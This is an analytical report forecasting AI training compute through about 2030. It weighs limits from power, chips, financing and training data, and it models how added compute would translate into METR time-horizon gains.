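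The update's figures imply another ceiling, set by the world's installed AI compute. The largest runs used about 2.5% of it, and training compute was growing 4 to 5 times a year while installed compute grew 2.3 times. At those rates, the share roughly doubles each year. It would reach 26%, the most that the 2024 analysis expected one run to use, in early 2029, or somewhat later if runs get longer. After that, the largest runs could grow only about as fast as installed compute.

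### Power: enough overall, late at particular sites

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They divided the growth in training compute, 4 to 5 times a year, by the yearly gains in chip efficiency and run length. They combined this with the historical trend in power use to get growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, starting from a little over 100 MW. The estimate is of the power developers would need to stay on trend, and they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply it.

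Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that the American build-out was probably enough for training runs of about 10 GW. Total capacity has grown faster than Epoch AI expected in 2024. The data centres in Epoch AI's database have 20.4 GW of facility power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. If the remaining compute uses as much power per unit and half of the total is in the United States, American AI data centres have about 22 GW, almost three-quarters of the 30 GW in the central estimate for 2030. The uncertainty in the 46% figure alone gives a range of 13 to 34 GW.

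Power at a single site is a tighter limit. Colossus 2, at about 1.25 GW of IT power, is already within the 2024 range for one campus. If the single-site record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4 GW in spring 2028, but Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion and Project Jupiter will each be under 2 GW in 2028. A 4 GW training run before 2029 would therefore probably need several linked sites. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that adding enough fibre between sites would be cheap compared with the chips.

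Lead times for power vary widely. In 2024 Epoch AI put them at under two years for gas and solar plants, up to two years for transformers, about five years for a new plant's grid connection and about ten years for transmission lines. Developers avoid the longest waits by generating electricity on site, which is part of the reason the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Money is rarely the obstacle. On Goldman Sachs's figures, new power supply is only about 6% of the cost of a data centre, so paying double for it would raise the total by only about 6%. But extra money didn't get Project Jupiter its air permit or bring power to Meta's tents in Ohio in time.

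### Chips: memory is the current bottleneck

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. Logic dies do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them holds the data, and advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic dies and does the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Memory became the new bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Advanced logic may run short next, because Nvidia's Rubin chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which makes smaller and more efficient circuits.

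Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of the packaging and memory these chips need in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. The high shares are weak evidence of a shortage, because these kinds of packaging and memory have few other uses and AI companies would take most of the supply even in a glut. Stronger evidence is that all three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can make, and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. AI companies could get more advanced logic by outbidding phone makers for existing capacity, which is much quicker than building a factory.

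A chip takes about 16 weeks from the logic die to shipment, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before shipment. A memory shortage therefore affects chip sales about two months later. Upgrading a factory to add capacity takes about two years, and building a new one takes three to five.

*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company has about 25 construction projects under way. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and will add another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028. It kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) adds that management still sees demand for AI chips far above supply. The Arizona and Taiwan factories can't do much to increase compute before 2028, even if developers announce more data centres.

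Even so, chip supply is ahead of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. If one developer used 26% of the world's chips for a training run, the world would need about 385 million H100-equivalents for that run to use 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 385 million in early 2029. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures used 16-bit arithmetic and newer chips gain more in 8-bit. Supply can jump despite the memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much compute as in the second.

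### Money: available, for now

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make over $1 trillion in capital expenditures in 2027. Their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic financed its computing build-out. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the build-out, much of it arranged within a few months in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

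About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which earns money from the chips, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support carries 8.5%. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap, because lenders without it are also last in line for repayment. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power, and Google partly guarantees their rent.

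Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027, but the case is weaker for later years. Most lenders relied on a supplier's promise, and the suppliers would all face losses at the same time if demand for AI fell. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At the first deal's price, that could require close to $700 billion.

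Money becomes a larger problem when the leading labs can no longer grow by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that total capital spending would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep the labs' compute growing fourfold a year. That would be affordable only if the whole economy grew much faster. Money could therefore plausibly be the limiting input in 2029 or 2030, though it isn't today.

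Continued lending depends on customer demand, which is currently growing faster than supply. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimated that at the end of 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests common in programming. They expect this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about tenfold a year. Even if supply started at 20 billion and demand at 4 billion, demand would catch up with supply in about 18 months at those growth rates.

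The demand figures are rough, because they come from Google's traffic, an estimate of all providers' traffic and usage by engineers at Apple and Meta, and they don't show which models produced the tokens. But they are consistent with the hourly price of renting a chip, which rose by about 30% in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some capital spending goes on leases, power contracts and maintenance, so even record budgets weren't buying enough compute. A lab that is short of compute also has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

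### Comparing the ceilings for 2027

The figures so far allow a rough comparison of chip and power supply in 2027. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so manufacturers sold about 13.3 million that year. SynMax expected a little over 20 GW of American data centres to open in 2027. If the US adds 22 GW and the rest of the world adds as much, the total would be 44 GW of facility power, or 34 GW of IT power.

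| Ceiling on new compute in 2027 | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year | 13.3 million × 2.5 × 2.5 | 83 million |
| Powered sites, with chips as efficient as Colossus 2's | 34 GW × 1,160 per MW | 39 million |
| Powered sites, with chips as efficient as Hyperion's | 34 GW × 2,200 per MW | 75 million |

On these numbers, powered sites run short before chips, and a forecast from chip sales alone could be too high by a factor of two. But the margin is small if most of the new chips are Rubins. The memory shortage could also hold sales growth below 2.5 times, and at 2.3 times chips would run short first in the Hyperion case. SynMax's total may miss unannounced sites, and owners can refit old data centres with new chips. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year, which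 suggests that sites weren't holding up chips a year ago. For 2027, a forecaster should model both limits and expect companies to differ in which one they reach first.

### The lead-time argument

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer build times would slow the growth of compute. Returns on AI are uncertain, so investors prefer to expand in stages and see how each one pays off before funding the next. Larger stages take longer to build, so investors wait longer for those results.

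| Lab's investment in compute | What it mainly requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

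The lead time rises by four to five years over the four tenfold increases from $30 million to $300 billion, or about one year for each. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030. They estimate that longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

A trillion dollars is 1.8 tenfold steps above $15 billion, but the delay is more than 1.8 years because the waits accumulate. One way to reproduce the result is to treat each 2.2-fold increase as a stage that would take a year at the old pace. Since 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold step, each stage takes 0.34 years longer than the one before.

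| Value of compute | Date at steady growth | Extra time for this stage | Date with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | – | Mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | 0 years | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | 0.34 years | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | 0.68 years | Mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | Mid-2029 | 1.03 years | Mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | Mid-2030 | 1.37 years | Late 2033 |
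| $1 trillion (part of a stage) | Late 2030 | 0.56 years | Late 2034 |

The date is sensitive to the assumption that each tenfold step adds a year. Near the end of their essay, Edelman and Ho write as if each step added eight months, and say that four is plausible. The same calculation gives mid-2033 with eight months and early 2032 with four.

### How the argument has done so far

Spending on compute has grown faster than the 2.2 times a year that Edelman and Ho assumed. By November 2026, OpenAI's was growing about 3 times a year and Anthropic's about 4 times. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Edelman and Ho derived their rate from OpenAI's spending of roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, which at that rate would have reached $29 billion a year later. OpenAI has instead committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch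 AI (2026). If spending triples each year, the staged calculation puts the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2031 instead of late 2034.

These figures don't refute the argument, because a lab can expand by renting data centres that already exist. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which had been running since 2024. Some of the extra spending also reflects higher prices. If OpenAI paid 30% more for each unit of compute, tripling its spending would buy only 2.3 times as much, though long contracts have probably protected it from part of the price increase.

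The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is a fairer test, because the industry as a whole can't get around a shortage by renting. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth is slower than the growth in the two labs' spending, but it has not yet shown the gradual slowdown that longer lead times should cause. The labs' own plans do imply a slight slowdown. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 GW. Its forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies growth of about 2.5-fold a year, if that means 12 GW.

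One objection Edelman and Ho raise to their own argument is that builders may get faster, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days. Later evidence from data centres supports this. Amazon's New Carlisle campus took about two years to pass 1 GW, the short end of their range. Chip factories may also be getting faster to build. TSMC's additional factory in Taiwan should start production less than two years after the October announcement, compared with four to five years in the table, although TSMC may have begun preparing much earlier.

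Investors may also not need to wait for a finished cluster to see whether AI pays. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Lenders backed much of Anthropic's build-out before its revenue jumped, so they were acting on expected returns. This is the strongest evidence against the argument, which depends on investors pausing between stages. It is also the most likely to change, because one bad year for revenue would give investors a reason to pause.

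Governments could shorten the schedule further by issuing permits faster or providing direct funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. So far, state authorities have more often lengthened it, as in Texas and New Mexico.

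## Planning for training data

Training data is harder to forecast from plans than power or chips because a company can collect or generate it without a permit, a grid connection or a building that shows up on satellite images. Developers also disclose very little about it. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, it didn't say how much text it had used for any of the models.

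Outsiders can observe a few things, including licensing. By June 2024 OpenAI and Google were racing to secure good text and sometimes paying for it, according to the news outlet Cheddar. A forecaster can learn from a licensing deal whose text a developer may use, but seldom how many tokens that text contains.

Court rulings can change how much text is legally available, and settlements put a price on past copying. Linford (2026), in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*, reports that an adviser to the European Union's top court considered training on press articles lawful, while a judge in São Paulo ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian news. Governments also occasionally announce plans for data. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Beijing has a 2028 plan for national AI datasets and that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content.

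Some developers of open models publish the size of their datasets. Most sellers of expert-written tasks and training environments are separate companies, so their revenue and fundraising sometimes become public.

### How much public text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In June 2024 they forecast that developers would start training on datasets of that size between 2026 and 2032. The estimate leaves out private messages, images and video.

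In an earlier forecast, published in 2022, the same researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and wrongly expected developers to use it all by 2024. According to Epoch AI, two later findings raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold. Models could also be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which increased it by another factor of 2 to 5.

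The figure of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes repeated passes through the data, so multiplying it by the number of passes counts repetition twice. Dividing it by 2 to 5 gives roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised the estimate since 2024. New writing won't change it much, because web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to the figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Elon Musk said in early 2025 that AI companies had run out of human knowledge to train on in 2024 (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*), which would have been earlier than in any of Epoch AI's scenarios.

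### How many tokens a training run needs

Two rules link compute to text. The first gives the compute needed to train a model:

*training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens*

For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training corrects it. The second rule, from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues known as Chinchilla, is that a given amount of compute produces the lowest loss with about 20 tokens per parameter. Combining the two gives:

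*tokens = √(training compute ÷ 0.3)*

A run with 100 times the compute therefore needs only 10 times the text. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to models that use all their parameters for every token, and other studies have found somewhat different ratios.

Developers often use more text than this. A smaller model trained on more tokens costs less to run, so this "overtraining" saves money when a model has many users. Epoch AI estimates that Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of 10, which means 200 tokens per parameter, or about 14 trillion tokens. With the same compute, overtraining by a factor of 10 multiplies the number of tokens by √10, or about 3.2.

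| Training run | FLOP | Parameters at the optimal ratio | Tokens at the optimal ratio | Tokens if overtrained 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 129 trillion |
| 1 GW of GB200 chips for 100 days | 5.2 × 10^27 | 6.6 trillion | 132 trillion | 416 trillion |
| Epoch AI's 2025 forecast for 2030 | 10^29 | 29 trillion | 577 trillion | 1,826 trillion |

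These figures assume that the whole run is pretraining. Any compute that goes to reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text.

### How a data limit enters a compute forecast

The same rule also gives the largest training run that a given amount of text supports at the optimal ratio. The dates below assume that the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025.

| Usable text | Largest run at the optimal ratio | Compared with Grok 4 | When the largest run would pass it |
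|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 times | Late 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 54 times | Early 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 600 times | Late 2029 |

Compute grows with the square of the text, so a tenfold uncertainty about text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about compute. Epoch AI's more detailed model gives 5 × 10^28 FLOP for the central estimate, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach that level in 2028.

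Nothing stops a developer from running a larger training run than its text supports. The data limit lowers the return on compute, which the Chinchilla formula for loss makes clear:

*loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β*

E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and researchers estimate the other constants from past training runs. Once the text runs out, the last term stops shrinking, but a larger model still reduces the middle term. Epoch AI calculated that enlarging the model on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could bring the same improvement as 100 times more compute would with unlimited text, after which the gains level off. Reaching that point would take far more than 100 times the compute.

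A forecaster can bound the effect of limited text with two extreme cases. Suppose the largest run in 2030 uses 10^29 FLOP, 200 times as much as Grok 4. If compute beyond the central text limit added nothing, the run would be equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is still 54 times Grok 4's compute, or three-quarters of the planned growth on a log scale. If developers can fully replace the missing text, the forecaster should count all 10^29 FLOP.

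### Repeating text

The value of repetition depends heavily on the size of the model, according to Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some of them on up to 64 passes through the same text, and measured how much new text would have given the same loss. Their results fit this formula:

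*value of the extra passes = R × (1 − e^(−extra passes ÷ R))*

The value is in multiples of the original text, and R is the most that repetition can ever add. R falls as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter rises. With their fitted constants and 20 tokens per parameter, four passes (three of them extra) are worth:

| Model size | R | Four passes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, the largest tested | 4.0 | 3.1 times the original text |
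| 7 billion, extrapolated | 1.5 | 2.3 times |
| 70 billion, extrapolated | 0.6 | 1.6 times |

For the models with trillions of parameters in the earlier table, the formula implies that repeating text would add almost nothing. This extrapolates the fit by a factor of thousands, so it is only a warning. But Epoch AI's estimate of the stock relied on an older study that treated R as the same for every model, and Qin and colleagues found that this assumption fitted their data much worse. If repetition added nothing at the largest scale, the 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text would support runs of only 1.1 to 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run on one gigawatt of GB200 chips falls within that range.

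Better training methods can reduce the harm from repeating text. Too many passes make a model memorise its training text, so that it predicts new text worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, cut this effect by about 70% with strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. They also found that developers short of text should train a larger model for fewer passes. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached a loss of 2.88 (lower is better). A model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes, which the Chinchilla formula recommends if it treats repeated text as new, reached 3.02.

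Kim and colleagues have the best evidence that compute can substitute for text. They trained on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With ordinary methods, loss eventually rose as they added parameters or passes over the text. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual level, trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to ever larger and more numerous models, they estimated that ordinary methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss of this approach. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but they trained a single small model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

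The ordinary method in the comparison already repeats data, so the gain would come on top of the 300 trillion tokens. A run of 10^29 FLOP needs 1.9 times that stock, so less than half of the gain would be enough. However, 300 trillion tokens is 1.5 million times as much text as the main experiment used. Kim and colleagues' tests with somewhat more text suggest that the gain persists, but nobody has published a test anywhere near the size of a leading model.

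### Synthetic text

Synthetic text is text written by a model. Developers can ask a model to write new material or to rephrase existing web pages, for example as questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI and the developer of Kimi, among others, have used substantial compute for rephrasing. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data services.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text were no faster. Models trained on mixtures that included textbooks written from scratch by a model showed signs of "model collapse",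 in which models get worse by learning from other models' output.

Qin and colleagues paraphrased each document up to 16 times and found that this helped mainly small models with little text. Their fit predicts almost no benefit for models of 7 billion parameters or more. This may be compatible with Kang and colleagues' result, because Kang and colleagues measured how much faster a model learned, while Qin and colleagues measured how much a model could learn from a fixed collection of text. A developer can save a lot of compute by rephrasing and still run out of new information. Qin and colleagues' measurement is more relevant to forecasting the data limit, but their paraphrases came from a small model, and a stronger one might add knowledge of its own.

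### Reinforcement learning and the market for tasks

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs tasks and a way to score the model's answers. A training environment combines the two. One example is a copy of a shopping website where an AI agent has to place an order. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies sell environments. Website copies often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

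Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates how much compute one task can use. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the task uses 32 million tokens and $480 of compute in one training run. A $1 billion run would then need about 2.1 million tasks if it used each one once. If the attempts cost a fifth as much, it would need over 10 million. Developers haven't published enough to settle which figure is closer to the true number.

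Mechanize assumes that a developer uses each task in five runs, at a total compute cost of $2,400, and argues that this spending justifies paying high prices for good tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers agree. Still, the arithmetic suggests that planned compute will create large demand for tasks. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain in Epoch AI's newsletter.

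Revenue at the supplier Mercor gives a rough idea of how the market is growing. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, researchers and other experts to write tasks and judge answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% in a year, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*). In June its sales were running at $2 billion a year, and it told investors to expect $2.8 billion by December. In July it bought a company that builds training environments (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). For training data, sales forecasts like Mercor's are the closest equivalent to the construction pipeline for data centres. But they are in dollars, and about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its experts, so a rise in revenue can mean more tasks or just more expensive ones.

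More tasks also won't help every field equally. Reinforcement learning has worked best in areas like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most over GPT-4o in these areas.

### Will data cap the return on compute?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. Andrew Duncan of Britain's Alan Turing Institute expects diminishing returns from synthetic text. Mechanize's argument implies that a lack of data could also limit reinforcement learning, because it treats data and compute as complements, so that a developer with too little of one wastes much of the other. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, data and compute are partly substitutes. Epoch AI expected developers to find ways round a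 shortage of data, since they would spend much more on the problem once text became scarce.

Recent results from OpenAI seem to favour the optimists. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve. OpenAI attributes the faster decline mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

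But under the central estimate of the stock, data doesn't run short until about 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 is consistent with both views. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, and in 2024 Epoch AI named programming as one of the few areas where synthetic data had reliably helped. A forecaster could reasonably apply no data discount to runs before 2028 in the central case and use the two extreme cases above for later years.

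The strongest evidence for a data cap would be a developer's loss on general text levelling off while its pretraining compute kept growing. Spending is easier to observe. Developers still spend far more on compute than on data, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. The most informative evidence against a cap would come from repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with models of tens of billions of parameters. If the fivefold saving in text held at that size, forecasters would have good reason to count most of the planned compute at full value.

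## From compute to capability

After projecting training compute and allowing for any shortage of data, a forecaster still needs a rule that turns compute into capability. The published rules are mostly similar in how they treat the effect of extra compute on a model when training methods stay the same, but they differ on whether methods improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. That difference can move a forecast by years.

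The oldest rules are scaling laws for pretraining loss, such as the Chinchilla formula. Developers use them to predict a large run's loss from a series of small runs, but the laws don't predict which abilities the model will have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to emerge as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

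Other rules link compute directly to a capability score, without predicting loss first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to a model's ECI score. At that rate, GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to about 22 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, scores should rise by about 17 points a year, slightly more than the recent trend of 14.

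### Time horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

*time horizon = F(A × C)*

*yearly increase in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ*

C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better methods, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much faster methods improve when researchers run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

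The derivation works with growth rates. Suppose a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε%. Effective compute grows at the growth rate of C plus the growth rate of A, so:

*growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)*

Dividing the equation for methods by A gives the growth rate of A. It rises as experiments expand and falls as ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, these two effects settle into a balance:

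*growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E*

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that methods get halfway to this balance within months, because compute is growing so quickly. They also assume that labs keep splitting their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow as fast as the total, which gives the main result:

*growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute*

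Horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if compute had been tripling each year, halving its growth rate would mean that it grew by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year.

Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and λ ÷ β at about 0.95. With those values, the time horizon should grow about nine-tenths as fast as compute, and in their data for OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate. An ε of 0.45 also means that doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, and ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

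Two steady trends don't show that one caused the other. Staff numbers and budgets also grew very quickly in those years, and a model built on either might have fitted the same data about as well.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size, but their developers trained them with nearly the same methods, so A is constant within a family. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

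They measured the horizon for Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred it for the other models from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The points levelled off slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, which raised the R² to 0.949.

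This is decent evidence that horizon follows a power law in compute over about four orders of magnitude, although Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It isn't evidence for the second equation, because the test deliberately holds methods constant and so can't show whether experimental compute is what improves them.

Some levelling off remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed ε to fall as compute grows, the fit improved again, to 0.972, and the slowdown delayed a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

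A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Growth rates fitted to the years since 2023 probably include some unusually easy doublings, which won't recur at horizons of many hours.

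### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, using OpenAI's figures for both. They took the company's projected spending up to 2030, assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and kept compute growing at its 2029–2030 pace after that. This gave the delays for one-month tasks, which were four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%. OpenAI has since changed its spending plans, so these delays are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a current forecast.

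A simpler example, also **illustrative**, shows how slower compute growth causes the delays. Suppose the leading model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon takes 3.4 doublings. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that is about 24 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to about 47 months.

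| Milestone | Doublings needed | No slowdown | Growth halves now | Growth halves in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 9 months | 19 months | 9 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 47 months | 24 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 98 months | 74 months |

Each doubling after the slowdown takes an extra seven months. If growth halves in two years' time, models will already have passed the week-long and month-long milestones, so only the year-long milestone is delayed. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it needs two more doublings to reach the same milestone, so a slowdown starting now would delay it by 14 months more than the 50% horizon.

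METR's more recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter than seven months. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | If compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months |
| 131 days | 15 months | 29 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |

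A forecaster who uses a shorter doubling time also has to recalculate the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth over the years used to estimate that doubling time. Combining horizon growth since 2024 with compute growth since 2018 would attribute a speed-up to compute that may have come from something else, such as reasoning models.

The doubling time is better established than the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the long-run pace.

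### From a gigawatt to a time horizon

The same rule can convert a planned data centre into a time horizon. The earlier example of 1 GW of GB200 chips running for 100 days came to 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP, 10.4 times Grok 4's training compute. METR measured Grok 4's horizon at 109 minutes in 2025. If the new run starts two years later and methods have improved 3.5-fold a year, then:

*effective compute: 10.4 × 3.5 × 3.5 = 127 times Grok 4's*

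*horizon: 127^0.454 = 9.0 times as long*

*109 minutes × 9.0 = about 16 hours*

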